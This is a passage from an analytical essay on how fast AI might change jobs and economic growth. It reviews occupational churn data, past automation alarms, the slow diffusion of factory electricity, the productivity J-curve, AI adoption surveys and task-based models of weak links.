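The finding about pay and employment is weaker. The data include 1,505 reports on 832 jobs, fewer than two per job, so most jobs offer at most one change to study, and errors in measuring that change would tend to hide a real effect. Restrepo later surveyed the empirical literature and found wide support for the view that automation displaces workers from the tasks it takes over. Scholl and Hanson nevertheless conclude that workers have "little to fear" even if a revolution comes. This goes too far, because they found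 no revolution and so couldn't have observed how one affects workers.

Their data also end three years before the release of ChatGPT. In May 2025 Hanson added a note to *No Recent Automation Revolution* saying Scholl had told him that five more years of data hardly change the results, but he gave no figures. Even with those years, the ratings would contain little about language models, because each annual O*NET release has new ratings for only about a hundred occupations and repeats old ones for the other eight hundred, according to Freeman and colleagues.

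### Turnover among occupations since 1850

Robert Atkinson and John Wu used census records to follow American occupations from 1850 to 2015 in *False Alarmism* (2017). They wrote it for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that campaigns for faster innovation. To measure what they call churn, they take the difference between each occupation's actual change in jobs and the change it would have had if it had grown as fast as total employment. They add up the sizes of these differences, whether positive or negative, and divide by the number of jobs at the start of the period.

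| Period | Churn |
|---|---|
| 1850–1870, each decade | over 50% |
| 1880–1900, both decades together | 22% |
| 1920–1980, each decade | over 25% |
| 1980–2000, each decade | about 20% |
| 2000–2010 | 14% |
| 2010–2015, five years | 6% |

These figures use job categories from 1950, which don't clearly distinguish occupations that appeared later. With categories from 2010, churn was 46% in the 1960s, 18% between 2000 and 2010, and 10% between 2010 and 2015. The 10% figure, which ITIF presents as part of a historic low, covers only five years. Ten years at that pace could have produced 20% churn, slightly more than in the previous decade.

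Deming and colleagues sort workers into about 20 groups of occupations and add up how much each group's share of employment changed. Sales, for instance, fell from 10.8% to 9.1% of jobs between 2012 and 2022, which adds 1.7 points to the total. They find that 1940 to 1970 was the most turbulent period since 1880 and that 1990 to 2017 was the calmest. Both series show low turnover while computers and the internet spread, but they use the same censuses, so neither independently confirms the other.

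Deming and colleagues and ITIF agree less about the late nineteenth century. Deming and colleagues rank 1880 to 1900 above any decade of the digital era, though they acknowledge that missing data for 1890 force them to treat the twenty years as one period. ITIF's figure for those twenty years is about the same as its figure for the 1980s alone.

The period of low turnover may have ended. Turnover between 2010 and 2019 was lower than in almost any earlier decade, but when Deming and colleagues extend the period to 2022, it is the highest since the 1970s. Some of the increase comes from comparing a twelve-year period with ten-year ones, and some from the pandemic. The researchers also point to a longer decline in retail sales jobs, which fell by 850,000 in the United States between 2013 and 2023, probably because of online shopping. They leave open whether the faster pace will last, and AI's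 effect on employment since 2022 is a separate dispute.

The pace was not steady in either series. Churn in the busiest decades was roughly two and a half to four times its 2000–2010 level. The series do support the weaker claim that large changes took generations. Farming employed more than 40% of American workers in 1880 and about 3% in 1970, and its share fell by about four percentage points a decade throughout. Blue-collar work stayed near 40% until 1960 and then declined at the same pace, to 20% by 2010. Otis developed the self-service elevator in the 1920s, but more than 114,000 people still worked as elevator operators in 1950, and the number approached zero only around 1990.

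However, turnover is not the same as automation. Turnover was so high in the 1850s and 1860s partly because millions of people took up farming as the country expanded westward. In the 1960s, schools hired 600,000 more secondary teachers because the baby boomers had reached their teens. Conversely, when a machine takes over half of an accountant's tasks and she fills the time with other work, no census records the change. Low turnover since 1990 could therefore mean that automation slowed or that more of it happened within occupations.

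ITIF tried to isolate technology's effect on jobs by judging whether an innovation had caused the gains or losses in each occupation. For the decade after 2000, it assumed that foreign trade caused half of the losses in manufacturing occupations. By these judgements, technology directly eliminated more jobs than it created in every decade from 1850 to 2010. Most replacement jobs came indirectly, as higher productivity lowered prices or raised wages and people spent the difference. The method is too rough to establish a rate of automation, but the results illustrate that displaced workers mainly moved into ordinary work that machines couldn't yet do.

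### Three alarms

Hanson claims that enthusiasm and alarm about automation keep returning. This is easy to confirm for the 1960s and the 2010s, but for the 1980s the evidence here is mostly his own recollection of the wave that drew him into AI research.

In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson set up a national commission on technology and automation. Deming and colleagues report that it recommended a guaranteed minimum income to support workers through the coming wave of disruption. They say the wave never came and that a larger share of the population works now than in 1964. That share is an imperfect test, since it rose partly because many more women took paid jobs.

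The alarm was also less mistaken than its reputation suggests. Occupational turnover in the 1960s was among the highest on record, and blue-collar work was beginning a fifty-year decline. People who feared for factory jobs were largely right, but they underestimated how much other work there would be. By ITIF's count, four kinds of job (building cleaners, freight and material movers, household cleaners, and secretaries) accounted for 56% of net job growth in that decade.

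The best-known warning of the 2010s came from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who estimated in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". With help from machine-learning researchers, they first labelled 70 of the 702 occupations in their data as automatable or not. According to *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (2016), they admitted doing this subjectively, by "eye balling" job descriptions. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) counts 37 occupations that they labelled automatable, though Hanson's review says 30. They then trained a program to reproduce the labels from nine job features, including finger dexterity, originality and negotiation, and used it to give all 702 occupations a risk score. The 47% is the share of employment in occupations that scored above 0.7.

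The program picked out 81% of the occupations labelled automatable, and 94% of those it picked out had that label. These figures measure agreement with some researchers' judgments in 2013, not whether those judgments were right. Other methods gave much lower estimates of the share of jobs at risk. ITIF reviewed the same 702 occupations by hand and put at most about 10% of jobs at risk. *The Future of Employment Revisited* (2021) cites an estimate, based on the tasks in each occupation, that 15% of workers in Germany were at risk. These estimates were made within a few years of each other, so most of the gap must come from the method and not from progress in machines.

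Frey and Osborne estimated what machines could technically do. They did not forecast how many employers would automate or how many people would lose their jobs, although many readers, including ITIF, took the figure that way. As a forecast of mass job loss, it did badly in its first ten years, when the US economy added more than 19 million jobs. But employment figures can't refute an estimate of what is technically possible, and this one covers the period until about 2033.

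Frey and Osborne's 2013 risk estimates may also have been too high for some occupations and too low for others. ITIF ridicules the high scores for barbers and fashion models. But Frey and Osborne assumed that the need for creativity, social intelligence and skilled handling of objects would limit automation. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, examine how robotics and language models have since reduced those limits. Some occupations that looked safe in 2013 probably look less safe now.

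Hanson's post *Automation* describes a 2019 Democratic presidential debate in which the moderator cited a study's estimate that about a quarter of American jobs could be lost to automation within ten years. Six of the twelve candidates addressed the subject. According to Deming and colleagues, the 2010s had some of the least occupational change of any decade since 1880. Public alarm about automation arose both in that quiet decade and in the turbulent 1960s, so it is a poor guide to what is happening to jobs.

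### How much the failed alarms prove

If people raise the alarm whether or not a large change is near, we learn very little from hearing it again. That is a good reason to ignore the alarm, but not to think a large change less likely than if nobody had raised it.

Three failed alarms are not enough on their own to put the chance of sudden change near zero. Suppose we start by treating every possible success rate for such alarms, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, the probability that the next alarm is right is 1/(*n* + 2), a result known as Laplace's rule of succession. Three failures give 20%, and it would take 98 to reach 1%. The starting assumption is too generous to alarmists for the 20% to be used as a forecast.

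A fair count of past forecasts would also include reassurances that aged badly. In 2017 ITIF argued that a new wave of technology would probably follow a lull of perhaps 20 to 25 years, partly because robots and AI were "still relatively rudimentary". ChatGPT appeared five years later. In his 2015 review, Hanson reported asking experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in 20 years. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration, and he calculated from this that many subfields would need another two to four centuries. AlphaGo won at Go the following year. One game does not refute an average across many subfields, and ITIF may still turn out to be right about productivity.

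The earlier alarms concerned machines with narrow abilities, which left people other work to move to. Summers-Stay and Erusian (2019), in *[ACC] Will Automation Lead To Economic Crisis?*, took opposite sides of the question, but both expect no mass unemployment until automation outpaces the creation of new jobs. They also expect the economy to "break" once AI can pick up a new job as quickly and cheaply as a person can. No machine in the 1960s, the 1980s or the 2010s came close to doing that, so we can't infer from the failure of those alarms what would happen if one did.

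Hanson fairly answers that every generation of alarmists has believed its own machines were different. Martin Ford, whose book Hanson was reviewing, said this of the machines of 2015 and offered impressive demonstrations as evidence, but several earlier generations had seen demonstrations that were just as impressive for their time. To show that a new machine doesn't belong in the same reference class as earlier ones, a critic would need evidence that it can learn the jobs displaced workers would otherwise move to, at a cost employers would accept.

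## Why new general-purpose technologies have spread slowly

Even a machine that could learn any job would change the economy only after employers put it to work. That has usually taken a long time for general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, which most industries come to use and which keep improving for decades. An invention first has to become a reliable product. Firms then buy it, find out which parts of their work it changes, and pay for the new buildings, skills and procedures it needs. Output per worker may not rise much until they have done most of this.

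The economic historian Paul David made factory electrification the standard example. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) asked why measured productivity was growing very slowly while microelectronics was advancing quickly. He answered that factories had also used electric power for decades before it did much for their productivity.

### How factories adopted electricity

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery a year later, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). The early motors had less than one horsepower. A former Edison employee designed stronger ones, and 250 of them were running in American cities by late 1886. So a usable product followed the invention within a few years, and most of the delay in adoption came afterwards.

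In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. The first large electric motors replaced only the engine. In some textile mills, a single motor drove more than a thousand looms through the old shafts and belts.

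Using a motor this way saved little money because fuel accounted for only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs. In the early 1890s, large factories could still run their machines more cheaply on steam.

The larger gains came from rearranging the factory. In the 1890s some firms began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Others later put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts. They could then place machines in the order the work passed through them, and run cranes where the shafts had been. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from enthusiasts, but they explain why owners eventually stopped judging motors by how much coal they saved.

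This rearrangement was expensive. Machines with individual motors often needed five to seven times as much total motor capacity as the same machines sharing one motor, and an old building might not suit the new layout. An owner whose steam-driven plant still worked had good reason to wait. One shoe factory in Maine was still using electric motors to turn its old shafts in 1962.

The table shows the spread of electric power alongside Devine's productivity figures for American manufacturing. The first share comes from David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*.

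| Year | Electric share of power driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | about 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | about half | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

(The 1919 share is approximate. Devine writes that electricity had overtaken steam by 1920, while David dates the 50% mark to the 1920s.)

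Between 1909 and 1919, electricity's share of factory power roughly doubled, yet output per hour grew by only about 1.1% a year. Over the next decade it grew by about 5.6% a year. David found that this faster growth was strongly associated with the spread of motors that drove machines directly. The motors' effect can't be fully separated from that of the production lines and management methods that came with them, but his explanation doesn't require this, because he argues that firms needed the whole combination.

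The history of electrification is good evidence that a general-purpose technology can take about 40 years to produce large productivity gains, but weaker evidence that those gains must arrive gradually. The growth rate of manufacturing output per hour rose roughly fivefold from one decade to the next, and a forecaster in 1919 who extended the trend of the previous 30 years would have missed the increase. Manufacturing was only one part of the economy, though, and the national trend in output per person stayed close to 2% growth a year.

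### The productivity J-curve

While firms reorganise, their measured productivity can stall or even fall. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, attribute this to how national accounts treat investment. Statisticians count a machine that a firm buys as part of the economy's output, but they mostly miss the value the firm gains when its employees spend a year redesigning procedures or learning to use the machine.

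Suppose a firm with 100 workers sells goods worth $10 million a year. It assigns ten workers to redesign how it operates, and sales fall to $9 million. Measured output per worker drops by 10%, although the ten workers may be creating an asset worth the missing $1 million. After the redesign, they return to their old jobs, sales rise to $12 million, and measured output per worker jumps by a third. Some of that jump is the return on the earlier investment, but statisticians attribute it to TFP because they didn't count the new procedures as capital. Official figures therefore understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

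Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting the hidden assets that go with computer hardware and software would raise US total factor productivity (TFP) at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. The 2018 draft of *The Productivity J-Curve* gives 11.3% for the end of 2004. These figures imply that official statistics understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. That would be a large correction to a growth rate that is often near 1%, but it is far too small to conceal explosive growth. The draft found the effect of AI "small but growing", using data that ended well before ChatGPT's release.

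The J-curve makes disappointing productivity figures hard to interpret, because we would expect them both before a surge and if firms were wasting their money. David expected computers to raise productivity eventually, but he warned that a recovery was not guaranteed, because firms can spend years on methods that they later abandon. Researchers can tell the two cases apart only by examining what the spending has produced within firms.

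David also compared how fast the two technologies spread. Electricity's share of factory power took 25 years to rise from about 0.5% to 38%. Computing took 18 years to make the same rise, measured by its share of the services that firms get from durable equipment, but only the computing figure is adjusted for improvements in quality. When he looked only at motors that drove machines directly, which mattered most for productivity, their early growth rate was almost identical to computing's. So the comparison doesn't clearly show that new technologies now spread faster.

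His account of the personal computer is also relevant to AI because it suggests that a technology's generality can widen its eventual effect while leaving buyers with more of the work of fitting it to a job. In the 1970s, manufacturers sold machines designed for a single job, such as word processing. The personal computer displaced many of them in the 1980s because it could do so many things, but users had to adapt it to each task, which proved costly.

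### Applying the precedent to AI

Based on this history, Robin Hanson expects AI to take decades to have a large effect. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, where GPT stands for general-purpose technology, he recalls that enthusiasts of the late 1990s told sceptical economists that they didn't understand the new economy. The economists expected the internet to take decades to have a large effect, as steam and electricity had, and Hanson thinks they were basically right. By a large effect he means one that is noticeable in GDP growth or in the share of people working, so his forecast is consistent with millions of people already paying for chatbots.

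Because Hanson sets AI's technical details aside, an impressive demonstration can't change his forecast. But he would have to make the same forecast for any general-purpose technology, including one that could do much of the adapting itself.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor try to identify what slows a new technology down. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of applications, and adoption. Narayanan's slides of the same name use programming as an example. A large language model is a method, and a code editor built on it is an application. Adoption begins when individuals use such tools to make simple apps, and people's habits adapt later, for example if they come to expect software made for them personally.

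Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own speed limit. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they must practise on real roads, where mistakes can kill people, and developing them took more than two decades.

A product can score well in tests and still fail in practice. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The test records often included that prescription, but an early warning has to come before doctors prescribe anything.

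Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Caution and regulation slow adoption in these areas. In ordinary offices, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the main obstacle to be knowledge that nobody has written down, such as a firm's habits. An AI system can't learn these from the internet, and what it learns in one firm may not help much in the next.

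Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's economic effects will take decades, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. Their conclusion doesn't depend on AI models being poor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that readers who came to agree with them because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood their view.

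In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor mostly extended the framework. Their *At a glance* lists essays from that year that apply it to legal services and software engineering. The title of one, *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, is a stronger claim than slow adoption could support. In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the changes to take decades.

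He came closest to a revision in a July 2026 keynote, published in the pair's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, where he made an exception for a discontinuity such as self-improving AI. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The exception is hard to reconcile with the 2025 essay. If slow adoption limits AI's effects however fast the methods improve, a sudden advance in methods shouldn't matter much, unless better AI could also speed up the later stages by building applications or reorganising firms. The effect would then depend on how much of this work AI can do, and we can't learn that from the history of electric motors.

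### Reasons AI might spread faster

Andrew McAfee, who studies technology and business at MIT, accepts that steam and electricity took decades to spread but expects generative AI to be quicker. In a passage Hanson quotes, he reasons that AI can spread over the internet and that people can use it in ordinary language. These are real advantages. Someone had to build, deliver and wire up every electric motor, whereas a new AI model can reach anyone with a browser on the day of its release.

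Hanson replies that firms need much more than access and a language interface to make money from AI, and that many have found it hard. The history of factory electrification mostly supports him on this point. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor was easy, and many firms had done it by the early 1890s, but the larger gains came only after factories changed their layouts. If AI follows the same pattern, instant access and a plain-language interface would remove only the shorter part of the delay.

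Second Thoughts has a better reply, which concerns the longer part of the delay. It suggests that AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas people had to adapt jobs to earlier technologies, as when they redesigned factories to use motors. A capable AI system could read a company's records, ask its employees how they work, write the software that links its databases and correct its own mistakes. If it could do all this cheaply, the firm might not have to reorganise much before it benefited, and history would be a poor guide to how long the delay would last.

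Even then, someone would have to give the system access to those records, and someone would have to answer for its errors. Employees may not want to explain their work to a possible replacement. Greater ability alone won't remove these obstacles, because they are partly matters of permission and trust. They would also differ a lot between a hospital and an advertising agency.

Second Thoughts adds that slow firms may not be able to hold back adoption. A start-up could build its whole business around AI and take customers from cautious rivals, or a country with few rules could adopt AI first. New factories were also among the first to electrify, and electrification still took decades. But a factory needs land and machinery to expand, while a software company can sometimes serve a million more customers by renting more computers. Competition could therefore speed up adoption considerably where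 the product is digital and mistakes do little harm.

Part of the case for slow adoption is also a recommendation by Narayanan and Kapoor that governments regulate dangerous uses of AI and that firms keep people in charge of it. Second Thoughts notes that the future they expect depends on society choosing to do this. A forecaster can predict that it will, but competitors under pressure might choose differently, and we can't infer their choice from the history of electric motors.

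### Reach and depth of use

A survey discussed in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Personal computers had reached only 20% within three years of their first mass-market release. McAfee is right on this measure. But computers were expensive, while trying a chatbot is free and takes a minute, so the two figures don't measure the same commitment.

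But the same survey found that most people used AI only occasionally, so it assisted with between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was between 0.125% and 0.875%, a quarter of the share of hours at both ends of the range. As a rough extrapolation from that ratio, productivity would rise by about 10% if people used equally helpful AI for 40% of their working hours. Spread over ten years, that is just under one percentage point of extra growth a year, well inside the range that Tom Cunningham found among economists.

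So wider use of AI that helps only as much as it did in 2024 would not produce explosive growth, even if it happened quickly. AI would also have to save far more time on each task, or do tasks without people. (Whether the remaining human tasks would then hold back total output is a separate problem.)

Reports from early 2026 still showed that AI was widely tried but not deeply adopted. The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* reports that more than half of Americans had tried large language models. Yet 80% of firms in a large survey by the National Bureau of Economic Research said that AI had no effect on their productivity or employment. In the last quarter of 2025, 38% of employees told the polling company Gallup that their workplace had integrated AI, almost the same share as in the quarter before. Even Sam Altman, who as head of OpenAI had a commercial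 interest in describing adoption as fast, said that the spread of AI seemed "surprisingly slow" compared with what was possible.

The article concludes that adoption had reached a plateau, which is too much to infer from one flat quarter. The survey of firms is more informative, but a count of firms can give a small shop the same weight as a large bank, so the 20% that noticed an effect might account for much more than 20% of output. Firms early in a J-curve would also report no productivity gain, as would firms that had bought chatbots and changed nothing else. The answers support Hanson's view that access comes well before economic benefit, but they don't show whether the remaining delay will be 5 years or 30.

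Working hours spent using AI may also become a worse measure of depth as the technology changes. They are a suitable measure for chatbots, which take up a person's time while in use. An AI agent that finishes a day's work after a two-minute instruction would add almost nothing to those hours, although it would replace far more labour than an afternoon of chatting. For agents, a survey would need to measure how much work employers accept from them and how much of that work people have to correct.

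## Why large gains in some tasks barely raise total output

Even if firms adopted AI quickly and trusted it with whole tasks, total output might rise only a little. Most products depend on many tasks, and even if AI does some of them very well, people still have to do the rest. Economists call a task a weak link if it limits total output no matter how productive the other tasks become. Michael Kremer, whose population model appeared earlier, built a theory of economic development on this idea in 1993. He named it after the O-rings of the space shuttle Challenger, rubber seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the shuttle in 1986.

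In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones of Stanford (not the Benjamin Jones who reviewed Davidson's report) applies the idea to computing. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

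### An economy made of tasks

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model economic growth around weak links. The figures here come from version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026, which they label preliminary. In their model, production requires a fixed list of tasks, and firms assign each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Acemoglu and Restrepo allow new tasks to appear, but Jones and Tonetti allow only new ways of doing existing tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, later with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

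Within a task, a machine can replace a worker completely. Between tasks, substitution is much harder. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Divide all tasks into two groups, with outputs *Y*₁ and *Y*₂. Total output *Y* then satisfies this equation:

1/*Y*^ρ = *a*₁/*Y*₁^ρ + *a*₂/*Y*₂^ρ, where ρ = (1 − σ)/σ

The constants *a*₁ and *a*₂ reflect how important each group is. If σ is below 1, ρ is positive. If *Y*₁ then grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero but the term for *Y*₂ stays the same, so total output rises only to a ceiling that depends on *Y*₂. If *Y*₂ falls to zero instead, its term becomes infinite and total output is zero, however large *Y*₁ is. So every task is essential when σ is below 1. When σ is 1 or more, total output grows without limit if either group's output does.

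If σ is 0.5, ρ equals 1, and output in the equation behaves like the number of trips a commuter can make in a fixed time. Suppose each trip combines 20 minutes on a train with a 40-minute walk. An infinitely fast train would still leave the 40-minute walk, so she could make only 1.5 times as many trips.

### The gain from doing some tasks perfectly

The same equation gives the one-off gain from making a group of tasks infinitely productive. In a competitive economy, each group's share of total cost equals its share of the right-hand side. Call the first group's share *s*. When that group's output becomes infinite, its term disappears, and the right-hand side shrinks to 1 − *s* of its old size. Writing *Y*′ for the new level of output,

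1/*Y*′^ρ = (1 − *s*)/*Y*^ρ

and therefore

*Y*′/*Y* = (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The commuter's train took a third of her time, so *s* is 1/3, and with σ at 0.5 the formula gives 1.5 again. Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which makes up about 2% of US GDP, and to cognitive work that someone could do remotely at a computer. They estimate that this cognitive work accounts for half of all labour income, or a third of GDP. The last row of the table covers hypothetical tasks that account for 95% of costs.

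| Tasks made infinitely productive | Share of cost | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive work | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 261% | 1,900% | about 800,000% |

(Jones and Tonetti give 18% for cognitive work at σ = 0.3, but the formula yields 19.0%.)

The published version of Charles Jones's essay has a similar example. He assumes that cognitive labour accounts for half of all inputs and finds that replacing all of it would raise GDP by 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2, and a gain of 35% if σ is 0.3.

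These gains are substantial compared with ordinary growth, though small compared with infinite productivity. A gain of 19% over ten years would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, nearly doubling the usual 2%. Growth would then fall back, because the formula describes a one-time increase in output, not a permanently faster rate.

The calculation also holds everything else fixed, so people whose tasks are taken over by machines do no other work. If they all moved to the tasks that still needed people and did them as well as the existing workers, the labour available for those tasks would double. With the same capital and σ at 0.3, output would then rise by about 48% instead of 19%. Few accountants could become competent electricians within a year or two, so the early gain would be smaller. Still, the 19% figure is low in large part because the calculation leaves displaced workers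 idle.

### What economists know about σ

The results in the table depend heavily on σ, which nobody can observe directly. Economists have instead estimated how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that favours a value of 0.3, a paper by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval with estimates between 0.5 and 0.7, and one by Alwyn Young with estimates of about 0.4 to 0.5. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on σ because firms also automate more tasks when machines become cheaper, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are. They therefore use 0.3, the lowest of these estimates.

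The history of computer prices supports an elasticity of substitution below 1. If tasks substituted easily for one another, firms would have shifted their spending towards computing as it became cheaper, and computers would have earned a growing share of national income. That share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computers are now in widespread use.

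This is good evidence that σ was below 1 for the price changes that firms have faced. It is much weaker evidence about infinitely productive machines, because a firm with almost free cognitive labour might redesign its products to need less of whatever remained scarce. Even the published estimates of σ imply a wide range of gains. With σ at 0.7, the top of Oberfield and Raval's range, perfect automation of cognitive work would raise output by about 158%, eight times the gain at 0.3.

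### Two forecasts from one formula

When AI makes only a small part of the economy somewhat cheaper, σ hardly affects the estimated gain in total output. Acemoglu's forecast, the lowest in Cunningham's collection, therefore doesn't depend on weak links. Aghion and Bunel use the same formula, which multiplies four inputs, and get a result ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs side by side.

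| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of value added, adjusted for exposure to AI | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Gain in TFP over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Three inputs together explain the gap. The formula multiplies them, so moderately higher assumptions for all three raise the estimated gain from negligible to about 0.7 percentage points a year. The share of tasks that AI could affect matters most, since raising it alone triples the result, and Acemoglu's figure for it dates from 2023.

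*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, uses a similar framework to explore three scenarios. In the most extreme one, AI could affect half of the relevant tasks by 2030, firms use it for 60% of the work in those tasks, and each use cuts costs by about 55%. The MIT Stone Center calculates that this would add 2.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth, about three times Aghion and Bunel's figure. The two milder scenarios would add only about 0.5 and 0.1 points, both below Aghion and Bunel's figure. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that GDP in 2030 would be 32% larger than without AI in the extreme scenario, 8.3% larger in the middle one and 1.6% larger in the mildest. These are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show that someone can take weak links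 seriously and still consider very large effects within a few years.

### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti also use their model to estimate how much automation has contributed to growth since 1950. In the model, a firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the firm saves nothing at first. The gain comes later because the machine keeps improving, while people improve slowly at any given task. Jones and Tonetti suggest that, without a computer, a graduate today would probably be only slightly better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate in 1950.

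They split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × machines' lead

Baseline growth combines people's improvement at their tasks with everything else that raises productivity. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people, in percentage points a year. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti estimate baseline growth of −0.1% a year and a lead of 3.6 points. Multiplying the lead by capital's 35% share and adding baseline growth gives roughly the actual TFP growth of 1.2% a year.

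They then ask what would have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of reaching 42%. Because machines would have been improving only at tasks that made up a shrinking share of the economy, at least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. The loss would have been smaller in farming, at 28%. If firms had stopped in 1987 instead, the loss would have been 20% in the computer industry, 50% in retail and in software, and 57% in car manufacturing.

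So past growth depended on machines moving into new tasks, not just improving at old ones. But that conclusion depends on the yearly rate of automation, which official statistics don't include, so Jones and Tonetti estimated it using ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They had it list 100 or more essential tasks in each industry that people could in principle do, and then estimate how far firms had automated each task in various years. They then averaged the estimates, weighting every task equally. By this measure, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

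Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and they plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary. Repetition would reveal inconsistency but not a bias common to all the answers. ChatGPT might overestimate automation every time, for example because published histories of an industry cover its new machines in more detail than the work that people kept doing.

Such an error could matter a great deal. When Jones and Tonetti halve the automation rate, the estimated lead of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and baseline growth rises from −0.1% to 1.1%. They leave the corresponding figure for lost growth blank, but with a lead that small, their method could establish a minimum loss of only a few percent of TFP growth, instead of 87%. Because the 0.1 is a lower limit, automation might still have been important, but the method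 could no longer show it.

The result is less sensitive to σ. With σ at 0.1, freezing automation would still have removed at least 57% of growth. With σ at 0.5, the figure is 134%, so productivity would have fallen after 1950.

### Extrapolating automation instead of growth

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including tasks in research. The economy then produces more and can pay for more research. They call this loop a flywheel.

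In Jones and Tonetti's simulation that continues the patterns of private business since 1950, annual growth in output per person rises from 2% to only about 2.5% by 2075. People in 2060 are 13% richer than under the old trend. Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions about the distant future: machines eventually do everything, 3% of tasks always need people, or the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. The results do not visibly differ for about 75 years.

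Even this cautious simulation creates a problem for the argument from steady trends, which assumes that the records of growth and automation support the same forecast. Extending the growth rate of the past 70 years gives 2% growth a year indefinitely, but extending the process of automation over the same period, and assuming that it caused most of the growth, gives acceleration. The two forecasts are close for the next ten or twenty years but completely different in the long run.

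The model predicts this acceleration, but it isn't visible in the data. By ChatGPT's estimates, the rate of automation in private business has been fairly stable since 1950 and has slowed slightly since 2000. The simulation also begins with an unexplained drag on productivity of 0.6 percentage points a year, which Jones and Tonetti let fade. That would raise growth even without a flywheel, so it accounts for some of the modest rise to 2.5%.

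In the case where human tasks shrink towards zero without disappearing, the long-run outcome depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. It measures how strongly growth feeds back on itself. If Φ is below 1 and population grows at a rate *n*, growth in output per person eventually settles at

*g* = Φ · *n*/(1 − Φ)

The estimate of Φ for private business is 0.95. With population growth of 1% a year, economic growth would eventually reach 19% a year, but only after a very long time. If Φ were 0.67, economic growth would stay at 2%. If Φ were above 1, economic growth would accelerate without limit.

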